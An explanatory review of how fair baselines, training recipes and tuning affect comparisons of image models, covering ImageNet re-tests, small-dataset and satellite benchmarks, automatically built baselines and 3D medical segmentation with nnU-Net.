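| Accuracy in % | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
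|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

The transformer is 0.3 points worse under one recipe and 1.2 points better under the other. Each comparison trains both models the same way, so either could appear in a paper as a controlled experiment.

The same problem affects larger networks. ViT-B has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50, but it scored the same 80.4% when Wightman's team trained it with the long ResNet-50 recipe. With its own published recipe, ViT-B reaches 81.8%. EfficientNetV2-rw-M fell from 84.8% with its own recipe to 80.6% with the ResNet-50 recipe. The likely reason is that larger networks can memorise more of the training set, so they need more regularisation. ResNet-152's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.4% when the team strengthened the regularisation in the medium recipe.

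"Equal training" could mean at least four things:

- The same settings for every architecture. This favours whichever architecture the settings suit best.
- The same tuning effort for each. This is fairer, but the result depends on which settings the search covers and how long it lasts.
- The best known recipe for each. This favours popular architectures, which more people have tuned.
- The same computing time. This can reverse a ranking based on equal epochs, because some networks take longer per epoch.

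Someone choosing a network for a fixed budget may care most about the last of these, but a claim that one design is inherently better should hold under several of them.

In *Which Transformer to Favor*, Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023) trained more than 45 models with the same settings, most of them transformers designed to be more efficient than the plain vision transformer. The plain version was still Pareto optimal on three of four efficiency measures, all except memory use when making predictions, meaning that no other model was both more efficient and more accurate. But the training recipe came from DeiT III, a paper on improving plain vision transformers, so it may favour them. Nauen and colleagues argue that the recipe is fair because almost all models scored higher than in their original papers. However, they also pretrained every model on the larger ImageNet-21k, and the additional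 data could raise a model's score even if the recipe suits it badly.

Using the same training settings also doesn't remove differences in pretraining. Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, fine-tuned nine small convolutional networks in the same way on three datasets. MobileNetV4-Conv-S, from 2024, needs three times as many operations as MobileNetV3-Small, from 2019, but scored 0.2 to 1.0 points lower. Shahriar cautions that the experiment compares architectures together with their pretrained weights. The older network also led by 1.0 to 2.6 points when both started from random weights. But each result comes from one run of at most 20 epochs, with settings not tuned for either network.

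### Battle of the Backbones

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared publicly available pretrained networks, or backbones, in more than 1,500 training runs. The tasks were classification, object detection, segmentation (labelling each pixel), retrieval, and classification and detection on images unlike the training data. On each task, every backbone got a hyperparameter search of the same size. To combine results across tasks, the team measured each backbone's score in standard deviations above or below the average of all backbones tested.

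ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k's human-supplied class labels, ranked first overall. SwinV2-Base, a transformer that mostly combines information within local windows, came second, and a plain transformer with CLIP pretraining came third. A supervised ConvNeXt-Base ranked first in five of the six task categories, and SwinV2 ranked first in the other, ordinary classification. These results support convolution, but not old and simple networks in general, because ConvNeXt borrows much of its design from transformers.

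Supervised pretraining lost most of its advantage when the pretraining data were more comparable. The winning supervised networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, while most self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, had been pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. Among ViT-Base networks, the self-supervised ones beat the supervised one pretrained on ImageNet-1k but lost to the one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With pretraining datasets of similar size, self-supervised or image-and-text pretraining did better on classification and retrieval. Supervised pretraining kept a clear lead on detection and segmentation.

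Goldblum and colleagues tested almost no network larger than ConvNeXt-Base. Among the networks they tested, plain transformers improved more consistently with size and pretraining data than convolutional networks did, so the researchers warn that transformers may pull ahead at very large scales.

Other evidence on scale is mixed. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that the model needed two to four times less pretraining compute than ResNets to reach the same performance. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) found that a newer convolutional design, pretrained on about four billion labelled images, matched vision transformers with comparable compute budgets on ImageNet.

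### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons mostly find that pretraining matters more than the choice between convolution and attention. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, a June 2026 entry to a competition on segmenting outdoor scenes, provides the clearest test because it keeps the architecture fixed. The same ConvNeXt scored 68.6% when pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. It scored 70.4% with DINOv3 weights, even though that training run had not finished. A DINOv3 transformer with 840 million parameters scored 74.7%, compared with 66.1% for a supervised SwinV2 with 3 billion.

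*DINOv3* (2025) trains the smaller models in its family, both transformers and ConvNeXts, to imitate a single self-supervised network with 7 billion weights. These smaller models outperform other model families on tasks that need a prediction for every part of an image, but only roughly match them on classification.

The best pretraining also depends on the images. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compared DINOv3 with supervised ImageNet pretraining for ConvNeXt. After full fine-tuning, DINOv3 gave the best results on every task with colour photographs, but supervised pretraining was better on X-rays. ConvNeXt beat ResNet-50 with either kind of pretraining, so architecture still made a difference.

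In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), the best convolutional network and the best transformers scored within a narrow range on images of cells. The p-values for accuracy were 0.07 and 0.20, but with only three seeds, the test could easily miss a real difference.

Architectural changes continue to bring small gains on ImageNet. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for a large transformer with updated components, against 85.4% for the best earlier vision transformer and 85.5% for the best convolutional network in its comparison. The new models use the DeiT III recipe with small modifications, which could matter when the lead is only half a point.

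### A new ImageNet test set

Years of tuning on the same 50,000 images could have produced networks that suited only those images, which would make the gains from both recipes and architectures illusory. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original collection process. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals, had crowd workers check the labels, and assembled 10,000 new test images, now known as ImageNet-V2.

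| Model | Original accuracy in % | New accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Each point gained on the old test images corresponds to about 1.1 points on the new ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.19. If later models had merely adapted to the old images, their gains would shrink on the new ones and this slope would be below 1.

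The drop probably occurred because the new images were harder. Recht's team made two other versions of the test set, favouring images that more crowd workers had recognised as members of the class. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on one and 2.1 points above it on the other. The results do not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount, but this would not affect comparisons between models. They are also too imprecise to separate models with nearly equal scores, because the confidence interval for each new score extends up to one point either side. The model ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the model ranked fourth came first.

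The same line predicts that the long ResNet-50 recipe, which scores 80.4% on the original images, should score 69.0% on ImageNet-V2, and the measured score is 68.7%. The accuracy of Beyer's 90-epoch transformer rose by 9.7 points on the original images and by 12.0 points on the new ones, from 52.2% to 64.2%. Better recipes therefore also improved accuracy on new images of the same kind.

### Transfer to other datasets

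Whether the gains carry over to other tasks is less certain. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, on six datasets that experts collected for practical purposes. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and schedule for each network. For networks above 70% on ImageNet, the table shows the average gain per ten points of ImageNet accuracy. Scores are out of 100.

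| Task | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

The eye-disease task still had room for improvement, so its flat results can't be explained by the task being too easy. Stronger augmentation alone added about 3 points. With larger images and more data as well, ResNet-50 scored 89.6 and the deeper ResNet-152 only 89.0, while the winning competition entry, a combination of several models, had reached 93.6. Earlier work had found consistent transfer to other benchmarks, but Fang and colleagues point out that those datasets, like ImageNet, came from the web.

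Gains from better recipes can fade in the same way. Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 from the old PyTorch weights and from their own. The long recipe's 4.3-point lead on ImageNet shrank to 0.2 points on car models, 0.3 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 0.7 on a collection of species photographs. It disappeared on flowers, though accuracy there was already 97.9%.

Applying a better recipe directly to the new task can improve accuracy much more. When Bello's team used their training methods on a ResNet for classifying video clips, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.4%.

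## Small image collections and satellite images

ImageNet has more than a thousand training images per class on average. Image collections of skin lesions or medieval manuscripts are often much smaller, because an expert has to label each image. *On the Effectiveness of Neural Ensembles for Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2021) calls a dataset small if it has at most tens or hundreds of images per class. Researchers have proposed many losses and network designs for such datasets. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared eight of them with plain cross-entropy, tuning every method on every dataset, as Musgrave and colleagues had done for retrieval losses.

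### Six small datasets

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, reduced | everyday objects and scenes | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| ciFAIR-10, reduced | tiny photographs | 10 | 500 | 10,000 |
| CUB200 | birds | 200 | 5,994 | 5,794 |
| EuroSAT, reduced | land cover from satellites | 10 | 500 | 19,500 |
| ISIC 2018, reduced | skin lesions | 7 | 560 | 1,944 |
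| CLaMM, reduced | medieval scripts | 12 | 600 | 2,000 |

ciFAIR-10 is a version of the popular CIFAR-10 dataset whose makers replaced the test images that duplicated training images, about 3.3% of the test set. Unlike in the retrieval benchmark, the same bird species appear in training and testing on CUB200.

All networks started from random weights. Pretraining is standard practice for bird photographs, but it is poorly suited to some of the other datasets. EuroSAT images have 13 channels, including wavelengths outside visible light, while a network pretrained on photographs takes only three. On the reduced EuroSAT, training from scratch with all 13 channels gave 9.5% higher accuracy than training with only red, green and blue.

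Four of the eight specialised methods change the network:

- Harmonic Networks build each filter as a learned mixture of fixed cosine patterns, which image compression also uses.
- Deep hybrid networks replace the first learned layers with a fixed mathematical transform.
- Full convolution changes how filters treat the edges of an image, so that the network cannot use the edges to work out where an object is.
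- Dual selective kernel networks have two parallel branches in each block and train a randomly chosen one at each step.

The other four methods change the loss or add a penalty. OLÉ pushes the features of different classes into perpendicular directions. The cosine loss depends only on the direction of the features, and T-vMF similarity adapts that idea to make classes more compact. The gradient penalty penalizes outputs that change sharply when the image changes slightly.

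### The search for settings

For each dataset, Brigato and colleagues used about 60% of the training images to train candidate networks and 40% to validate them. They searched over three general settings:

- the learning rate, from 0.0001 to 0.1;
- weight decay, from 0.00001 to 0.1;
- the batch size, from three options per dataset.

The same search also covered the specialised methods' own settings. Each method got 250 trials on ciFAIR-10 and EuroSAT and 100 on each of the other datasets. The search algorithm, ASHA, compares configurations during training and stops the weaker ones early, leaving more computing time for the promising ones. The team then trained each method ten times on all the training images with its best settings, and used the test set only afterwards.

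Tuning made a large difference. With a common default (learning rate 0.1, weight decay 0.0001), cross-entropy reached about 46% accuracy on ciFAIR-10, while the best combination in a grid of settings reached about 58%. That maximum could be slightly too high because the grid used test accuracy, but the search on validation images gave the same result, 58.2%.

Tuning only the learning rate would have missed most of this gain, because the small dataset needed much stronger weight decay than usual. Across the six datasets, the best weight decay for cross-entropy ranged from 0.0004 to 0.018, at least four times the default. The best learning rate ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0074, less than a tenth of the default.

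### Results on the small datasets

The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, in per cent. Each score is the mean of ten runs.

| Method | ImageNet | ciFAIR-10 | CUB200 | EuroSAT | ISIC | CLaMM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Networks | 46.4 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 92.1 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 68.7 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 45.0 | 58.2 | 71.4 | 90.3 | 67.2 | 75.3 | 67.9 |
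| Cosine loss plus cross-entropy | 44.4 | 51.7 | 70.8 | 88.8 | 64.5 | 69.3 | 64.9 |
| T-vMF similarity | 42.8 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 88.5 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 64.7 |
| Dual selective kernels | 45.2 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 91.3 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| OLÉ | 43.1 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 89.3 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 64.2 |
| Cosine loss | 37.2 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 88.5 | 62.4 | 68.9 | 62.7 |
| Full convolution | 36.6 | 55.0 | 64.9 | 90.8 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 62.1 |
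| Deep hybrid networks | 38.7 | 54.2 | 52.5 | 91.2 | 59.6 | 65.7 | 60.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 25.2 | 51.0 | 51.9 | 79.3 | 60.2 | 65.1 | 55.5 |

On average, plain cross-entropy beat seven of the eight methods by about 3 points or more. Two of the study's four researchers had invented the cosine loss, so bias toward their own method can't explain why it did worse than cross-entropy.

Describing the baseline as "competitive" understates how well Harmonic Networks did. They beat the baseline significantly on four datasets, lost significantly on ciFAIR-10 and roughly tied on CLaMM. They led by 3.2 points on skin lesions and by only 1.8 points on EuroSAT, though the EuroSAT lead still meant about a fifth fewer errors.

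Specialised designs in general also did best on EuroSAT. All four methods that change the network beat plain cross-entropy there, while all four that change the loss or add a penalty did worse. An average over six datasets hides this pattern, which would matter to someone who classifies satellite images.

Some features of the design favoured the baseline. Brigato and colleagues chose the number of epochs and the search budgets through preliminary experiments with cross-entropy. Methods with extra settings had more combinations to search but got the same number of trials. The team tested only the architecture of dual selective kernels because they could not reconstruct the original loss functions from the paper. They also switched off weight decay for the gradient penalty, which its inventors had proposed as a replacement. Since strong weight decay was so important for cross-entropy, its absence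 may be why the gradient penalty came last.

The search was also noisy. On ciFAIR-10, it compared settings on about 200 validation images, where an accuracy of 58% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. As in the retrieval re-test, the spread across the ten final runs does not include this uncertainty. The uncertainty matters little for gaps of 5 or 10 points, but another search could easily change the average difference of 0.8 points between Harmonic Networks and cross-entropy.

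### How weak the published baselines were

The original papers on three of the methods used the same network and similar data, so Brigato and colleagues could compare the published accuracy with their own.

| Method | Published baseline | Published method | Claimed gain | Tuned baseline | Method in re-test | Gain in re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks, small CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 54.7 | +8.2 | 58.2 | 54.2 | −4.0 |
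| Harmonic Networks, small CIFAR-10 | 52.2 | 58.4 | +6.2 | 58.2 | 56.5 | −1.7 |
| Full convolution, small ImageNet | 26.4 | 31.1 | +4.7 | 45.0 | 36.6 | −8.4 |

The two methods tested on CIFAR-10 scored 0.5 and 1.9 points below their published results, as expected, because ciFAIR-10 has a harder test set. The baseline rose by 6 to 19 points. This is strong evidence that the original teams had tuned their own methods much better than the baseline. The studies also used different random samples of training images, but that could hardly have raised only the baselines by this much.

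The same four researchers later surveyed the field in *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022). They again proposed a common benchmark, because earlier papers had each drawn their own random subsets of larger datasets.

### Pretrained models for satellite images

Satellite images are a harder test for simple baselines because a network can learn from millions of unlabelled images before it needs any labels. Several groups have used this approach to build foundation models, which are large pretrained networks intended for reuse on many tasks. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared ten such models with networks trained only on each task's labelled images.

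Five of the nine classification tasks came from a collection called GEO-Bench. The tasks included finding brick kilns and solar panels, identifying crops and classifying deforestation. Training sets had between 6,464 and 71,287 images, and the images had 3 to 18 channels.

For their own network, Xu and colleagues started from a wide ResNet, which has fewer layers than a typical ResNet but more features in each. They adapted it to each task in three steps:

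1. An automatic architecture search chose a kernel size and a dilation rate for each convolutional layer. The kernel size is the width of the layer's filters, and the dilation rate is the spacing between the pixels a filter reads. A filter three pixels wide with a dilation rate of 2 covers an area five pixels wide. The search trains one network that contains all the options, which is faster than training a separate network for each.
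2. ASHA tried 200 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum, dropout and random seed, for up to 20 epochs each.
3. The network trained for 200 epochs with the best combination, and the team kept the version with the best validation score.

The procedure is called DASHA. In genomics, where it could also choose a U-Net (a network that shrinks its input and then enlarges it again), it had the best average score across 18 tasks. In time-series forecasting, a tuned linear model came close to the best pretrained models.

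The table shows the satellite results. Scores are accuracy, or mean average precision for tasks in which an image can have several labels.

| Network | Weights, millions | Pretraining images | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOFA-Large | 337 | 8 million | 78.80 | 3.50 |
| DOFA-Base | 111 | 8 million | 78.44 | 4.50 |
| CROMA-Large | 312 | 2 million | 78.03 | 5.44 |
| Wide ResNet with DASHA | 32 | none | 77.85 | 6.06 |
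| SatMAE-Large | 303 | 700,000 | 77.75 | 7.56 |
| Satlas | 90 | 45 million | 77.47 | 6.33 |
| CROMA-Base | 91 | 2 million | 77.39 | 7.22 |
| Clay | 92 | 70 million | 77.33 | 7.50 |
| GFM | 87 | 1.3 million | 77.18 | 9.00 |
| ScaleMAE | 323 | 364,000 | 77.10 | 8.21 |
| SatMAE-Base | 86 | 700,000 | 76.99 | 9.89 |
| Swin-Base, pretrained on ImageNet | 87 | 14 million | 76.69 | 8.72 |
| U-Net | 17 | none | 75.73 | 9.94 |
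| Wide ResNet | 17 | none | 73.97 | 12.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | none | 73.76 | 13.22 |

The adapted network beat seven of the ten satellite models and came within a point of the best one, with about a tenth as many weights. All three standard networks scored lower than every pretrained model, and the wide ResNet gained 3.9 points from the architecture search and tuning together. These results support simple baselines less strongly than the small-data study, where tuning was enough without changing the network.

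### Where the satellite comparison is uneven

Detailed scores are available for six of the pretrained networks, but not for DOFA. The last column gives the best score among the six on each task. This favours pretraining, because the best network is chosen by its test score.

| Task | Channels | Wide ResNet | With DASHA | CROMA-Large | Best of six pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover, GEO-Bench version | 12 | 69.15 | 72.72 | 73.36 | 73.82 |
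| Brick kilns | 13 | 98.95 | 98.92 | 99.01 | 99.01 |
| So2Sat | 18 | 49.04 | 56.28 | 59.22 | 60.04 |
| Deforestation | 6 | 52.14 | 57.24 | 51.96 | 59.78 |
| Solar panels | 3 | 96.34 | 97.40 | 96.90 | 97.54 |
| Land cover, BigEarthNet | 12 | 80.48 | 86.09 | 87.98 | 87.98 |
| EuroSAT | 13 | 98.60 | 99.07 | 98.98 | 99.02 |
| Canadian crops | 12 | 72.05 | 75.69 | 76.56 | 76.56 |
| fMoW-Sentinel | 13 | 49.00 | 57.20 | 58.32 | 59.89 |

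CROMA accepts exactly 12 channels, so Xu and colleagues filled missing channels with zeros and removed extra ones. The zeros probably explain why CROMA-Large scored lower than a plain wide ResNet on deforestation, where they made up half of its input. Swin, which was trained on ordinary photographs, scored best of the six on that task and on solar panels.

The team also calculated averages without those two tasks. CROMA-Large's lead over the adapted network then grows from 78.03 against 77.85 on all nine tasks to 79.06 against 78.00, and SatMAE-Large also overtakes the adapted network, with 78.44. The result looks less favourable to supervised training when the images suit the pretrained models.

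Unequal tuning could bias the comparison in either direction. The search covered only four learning rates for the pretrained models but 200 combinations of settings for the adapted network. The pretrained models also scored consistently below their published results on older benchmarks, so better fine-tuning might have helped them. However, Xu and colleagues followed earlier papers in using no validation set for the pretrained models, so those models probably benefited from test-set feedback, while the adapted network's settings were chosen on validation images.

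The adapted network used less compute despite its larger search. Xu and colleagues put development and tuning at about 29 GPU-hours for the adapted network and 82 for CROMA-Large, plus 9 and 20 for final training. These figures exclude the compute used for pretraining, which matters less to someone who can download the finished model.

The smallest differences may be due to chance. The GEO-Bench test sets have about 1,000 images each, so an accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 0.18-point gap between CROMA-Large and the adapted network is too small to rank them.

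### Newer satellite models

Later papers report gains over supervised networks, but their baselines differ from the one Xu and colleagues built. *Earth AI* (2025) reports an average improvement of 14.93% over a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The team used the same training settings for each model except the learning rate, which it tuned separately. This is a reasonable test of whether satellite pretraining beats ImageNet pretraining, but it doesn't show that either beats a network tuned from scratch. In Xu and colleagues' study, the adapted wide ResNet outscored an ImageNet-pretrained Swin.

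*GeoSANE* (2026) describes a system that learns from existing models to generate the weights of a new network. On ten datasets, these networks beat the same architectures trained from random weights for the same number of epochs. But equal epochs favour the network with the better starting point. The small-data results suggest that training from scratch may need longer schedules and stronger regularisation.

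Comparing published scores is even less reliable. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers, using language models to extract the results and people to check them. They found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, with the same measure and apparently the same kind of evaluation. The scores differed by at least 5 points in 47 of these cases and by at least 10 in 18. For example, CROMA's score for mapping cashew plantations is 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another.

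The median difference was 0.1 points, so most published scores agree. But some papers copy results from others, and copied scores agree whether or not anyone could reproduce them. Corley and colleagues want every table to mark which baselines a paper's own team ran and which it copied.

They also found it hard to tell whether improvements came from better models or better data. Of 126 papers that name their pretraining data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used. A 2024 study by some of the same researchers found that the advantage of satellite models over ImageNet-pretrained networks shrank or vanished on common classification benchmarks once conditions such as image size were equal. In November 2026, *geo-eval-harness* (2026) introduced a shared evaluation tool for these models, another of the audit's recommendations.

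### Fewer labels

The usual argument for pretraining is that it reduces the need for labelled images. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving the best models only 20% of each task's training data. The result hardly changed, with just one satellite model beating the adapted network. However, 20% is still about 1,300 to 14,000 images per task, while most of the datasets in the small-data study had 500 or 600. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how these models compare when labelled images are truly scarce.

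There is some evidence that pretraining helps more when labels are scarcer. The review *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that Earth observation foundation models do not consistently outperform supervised baselines. It also cites a benchmark on which pretraining with several kinds of sensor data can help when labels are limited, although transfer to new regions remains difficult.

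*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) uses far fewer labels. AI agents built models for six tasks with 0.2% to 4.3% of the training labels, and these models achieved 69% to 100% of the score of versions built with all the labels. On OpenEarthMap, a land-cover mapping task scored by the overlap between predicted and true areas, ten labelled image tiles raised the score from 19.0 to 58.9, higher than a classic U-Net trained on all the labels. A tuned network trained on the same ten tiles would be a more informative comparison.

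### Automatically built baselines

Tuning a baseline takes time, and reviewers rarely have the means to do it. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested whether a language model could do the work. They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each presented a deep-learning method. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made five separate attempts at each task, writing one script per attempt. Each script could run for up to 30 minutes on four processor cores, without a GPU, internet access or pretrained weights. The test labels stayed outside the system.

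To compare tasks with different measures, Ellington and colleagues define simple baseline strength, the share of the deep method's advantage over a trivial predictor that the baseline recovers:

(baseline score − trivial score) / (deep method's score − trivial score).

A baseline's strength is the share of the deep method's improvement over a trivial predictor that the baseline achieves. It is 0% if the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor and 100% if it matches the deep method. In a task of estimating finger forces from neural recordings, a trivial predictor that always gives the average of the training values has an error of 5.59, and the deep method has an error of 1.95. A baseline with an error of 2.50 would have a strength of (2.50 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59), or 85%.

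A baseline with a high percentage strength can still have a much larger error than the deep method. For predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial error is 11.206 and the deep method's error is 0.254. A baseline with an error of 0.80 would have a strength of 95%, although its error would be more than three times the deep method's.

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the median attempt matched or beat the deep method. Script errors caused 23 of the 180 attempts to fail, and counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6%. The six tasks with a strength below 50% all used raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or atomic coordinates, but so did several tasks with a strength near 100%.

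These baselines were often less simple than the name suggests. The instructions asked for a reasonable model but did not require it to be simple. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The limits on computing and pretraining were the main constraints that kept the baselines simple.

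The comparison also shares some weaknesses with other re-tests. Ellington and colleagues took the deep methods' scores from the original papers. For 13 tasks, they compared a result on one split of the data with a published figure that covered several splits. The task descriptions usually stated the score to beat, and Claude may have seen some of the papers or datasets during its training.

On a separate set of nine tasks, mean strength was 88% with a single attempt and 96% with five hours of repeated revision, but with so few tasks the difference was not statistically significant. Knowledge of the task sometimes mattered more than computing time. For finger forces, the baseline's strength was 101% when the description asked for a separate model for each person and direction of movement, and 15% when Claude had the full paper but not that description.

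In another experiment on the nine tasks, Claude had only the paper's abstract and the data. Median strength fell from 83% with all the training examples to 62% with a tenth of them. The deep methods' scores still came from training on the full datasets, so this drop does not show that deep methods work better with little data.

None of the 36 tasks is image recognition. Most concern molecules, proteins or genes, though a few, such as inferring when neurons fire from calcium fluorescence, start from imaging data. Extending the method to vision would probably require looser limits, because the adapted satellite network needed 38 GPU-hours in all, and many of the strongest simple baselines in age estimation and retrieval depend on pretrained weights, which these rules forbid.

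## Three-dimensional medical image segmentation

Medical imaging has had an automatically configured segmentation baseline, nnU-Net, since 2018. It uses fixed rules to configure a network for each dataset. In a three-dimensional CT or MRI scan, the network labels each voxel, a small box of the scanned volume, as kidney, tumour or background, for example. Many later papers claimed better results with newer architectures. In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained these architectures alongside nnU-Net and found that most did not beat it.

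### The U-Net, nnU-Net and the Dice score

A U-Net's encoder shrinks the image step by step, so that each remaining position summarises a larger region. Its decoder then enlarges the result back to full size. Skip connections pass features from each encoder level to the decoder level of the same size, which restores detail such as the exact edge of a tumour.

A whole scan often needs too much GPU memory, so the network trains on patches, which are boxes cut out of the scan. nnU-Net automatically sets the patch size and the voxel spacing, the physical distance between neighbouring voxels. According to *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for cancer detection, it analyses the spacing, geometry and class balance of a new dataset, then sets the preprocessing, network depth, patch size, data augmentation and training hyperparameters. For one kidney CT dataset, it set the spacing to 1 × 0.78 × 0.78 mm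 and the patch size to 128 × 128 × 128 voxels. For heart MRI, where the slices are further apart, a larger version of nnU-Net set the spacing to 5 × 1.56 × 1.56 mm and used flatter patches of 20 × 256 × 224 voxels.

The usual measure is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region with the true one:

Dice = 2 × overlapping voxels / (predicted voxels + true voxels).

If a tumour has 100 voxels and the network marks 80, of which 72 are correct, the Dice score is 144/180, or 80%. High scores are harder to get on small structures because each wrong voxel lowers the score more. If the true and predicted regions each have 10 voxels and share 8 of them, the score is 80%. For an organ of 10,000 voxels, the same two-voxel mismatch gives 99.98%.

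### Nineteen configurations on six datasets

The re-test covers 19 configurations, including several sizes of the same design. The six datasets are BTCV and AMOS (abdominal organs), ACDC (heart), LiTS (liver tumours), BraTS (brain tumours) and KiTS (kidney tumours). Isensee and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so each fifth of a dataset was used once to test a network trained on the rest. That makes 570 training runs, each on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory.

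Each method used its own automatic configuration if it had one. Otherwise it used the published settings for the most similar dataset, or the defaults if there was only one set. The learning rate was lowered only when training failed to converge.

The table shows Dice scores in per cent for ten configurations. ResEnc is a version of nnU-Net whose encoder has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output as in a ResNet. The last column gives the GPU-hours for one training run.

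| Configuration | BTCV | ACDC | LiTS | BraTS | KiTS | AMOS | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | 83.08 | 91.54 | 80.09 | 91.24 | 86.04 | 88.64 | 9 |
| ResEnc M (nnU-Net) | 83.31 | 91.99 | 80.75 | 91.26 | 86.79 | 88.77 | 12 |
| ResEnc L (nnU-Net) | 83.35 | 91.69 | 81.60 | 91.13 | 88.17 | 89.41 | 35 |
| ResEnc XL (nnU-Net) | 83.28 | 91.48 | 81.19 | 91.18 | 88.67 | 89.68 | 66 |
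| MedNeXt, small filters | 84.70 | 92.65 | 82.14 | 91.35 | 88.25 | 89.62 | 68 |
| MedNeXt, large filters | 85.04 | 92.62 | 82.34 | 91.50 | 87.74 | 89.73 | 233 |
| CoTr (transformer hybrid) | 81.95 | 90.56 | 79.10 | 90.73 | 84.59 | 88.02 | 18 |
| SwinUNETR (transformer) | 78.89 | 91.29 | 76.50 | 90.68 | 81.27 | 83.81 | 15 |
| SwinUNETR, version 2 | 80.85 | 92.01 | 77.85 | 90.74 | 84.14 | 86.24 | 15 |
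| nnFormer (transformer) | 80.86 | 92.40 | 77.40 | 90.22 | 75.85 | 81.55 | 8 |

The four transformer configurations scored below the original nnU-Net in 22 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions were nnFormer and the second SwinUNETR on ACDC. On KiTS the original nnU-Net led SwinUNETR by almost five points and nnFormer by ten.

Architecture still made a difference. MedNeXt, which uses ConvNeXt blocks in a U-Net, had the best score on every dataset except KiTS. Part of its lead came from preprocessing, however. MedNeXt resamples scans to a spacing of 1 mm in every direction, while nnU-Net often keeps the slices further apart. When Isensee and colleagues used the 1 mm spacing for ResEnc L, its score on ACDC rose from 91.69 to 92.64, practically level with MedNeXt. On BTCV, the change closed about half the gap.

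Larger models did better on the harder datasets. Going from ResEnc M to XL raised the score by 1.9 points on KiTS and 0.9 on AMOS, but did not raise it on BTCV or BraTS. If a paper compares a large new model only with the original nnU-Net, the new model could score two points higher on KiTS just because it is larger.

### The network without its Mamba layers

U-Mamba, published in January 2024, adds Mamba layers to a U-Net. A Mamba layer processes the positions of an image in sequence and keeps a running summary, so it can connect distant parts of a scan with less computation than a transformer. One version uses these layers throughout the encoder, while the other uses them only in the bottleneck, the deepest level of the network.

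U-Mamba also has residual connections in its encoder, which the nnU-Net baseline in the original paper lacked. Isensee and colleagues isolated the effect of the Mamba layers by switching them off and keeping everything else the same.

| Network | BTCV | ACDC | LiTS | BraTS | KiTS | AMOS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, original | 83.08 | 91.54 | 80.09 | 91.24 | 86.04 | 88.64 | 86.77 |
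| U-Mamba without Mamba layers | 83.69 | 91.89 | 80.57 | 91.26 | 85.98 | 89.04 | 87.07 |
| U-Mamba, bottleneck | 83.51 | 91.79 | 80.40 | 91.26 | 86.22 | 89.13 | 87.05 |
| U-Mamba, encoder | 82.41 | 91.22 | 80.27 | 90.91 | 86.34 | 88.38 | 86.59 |

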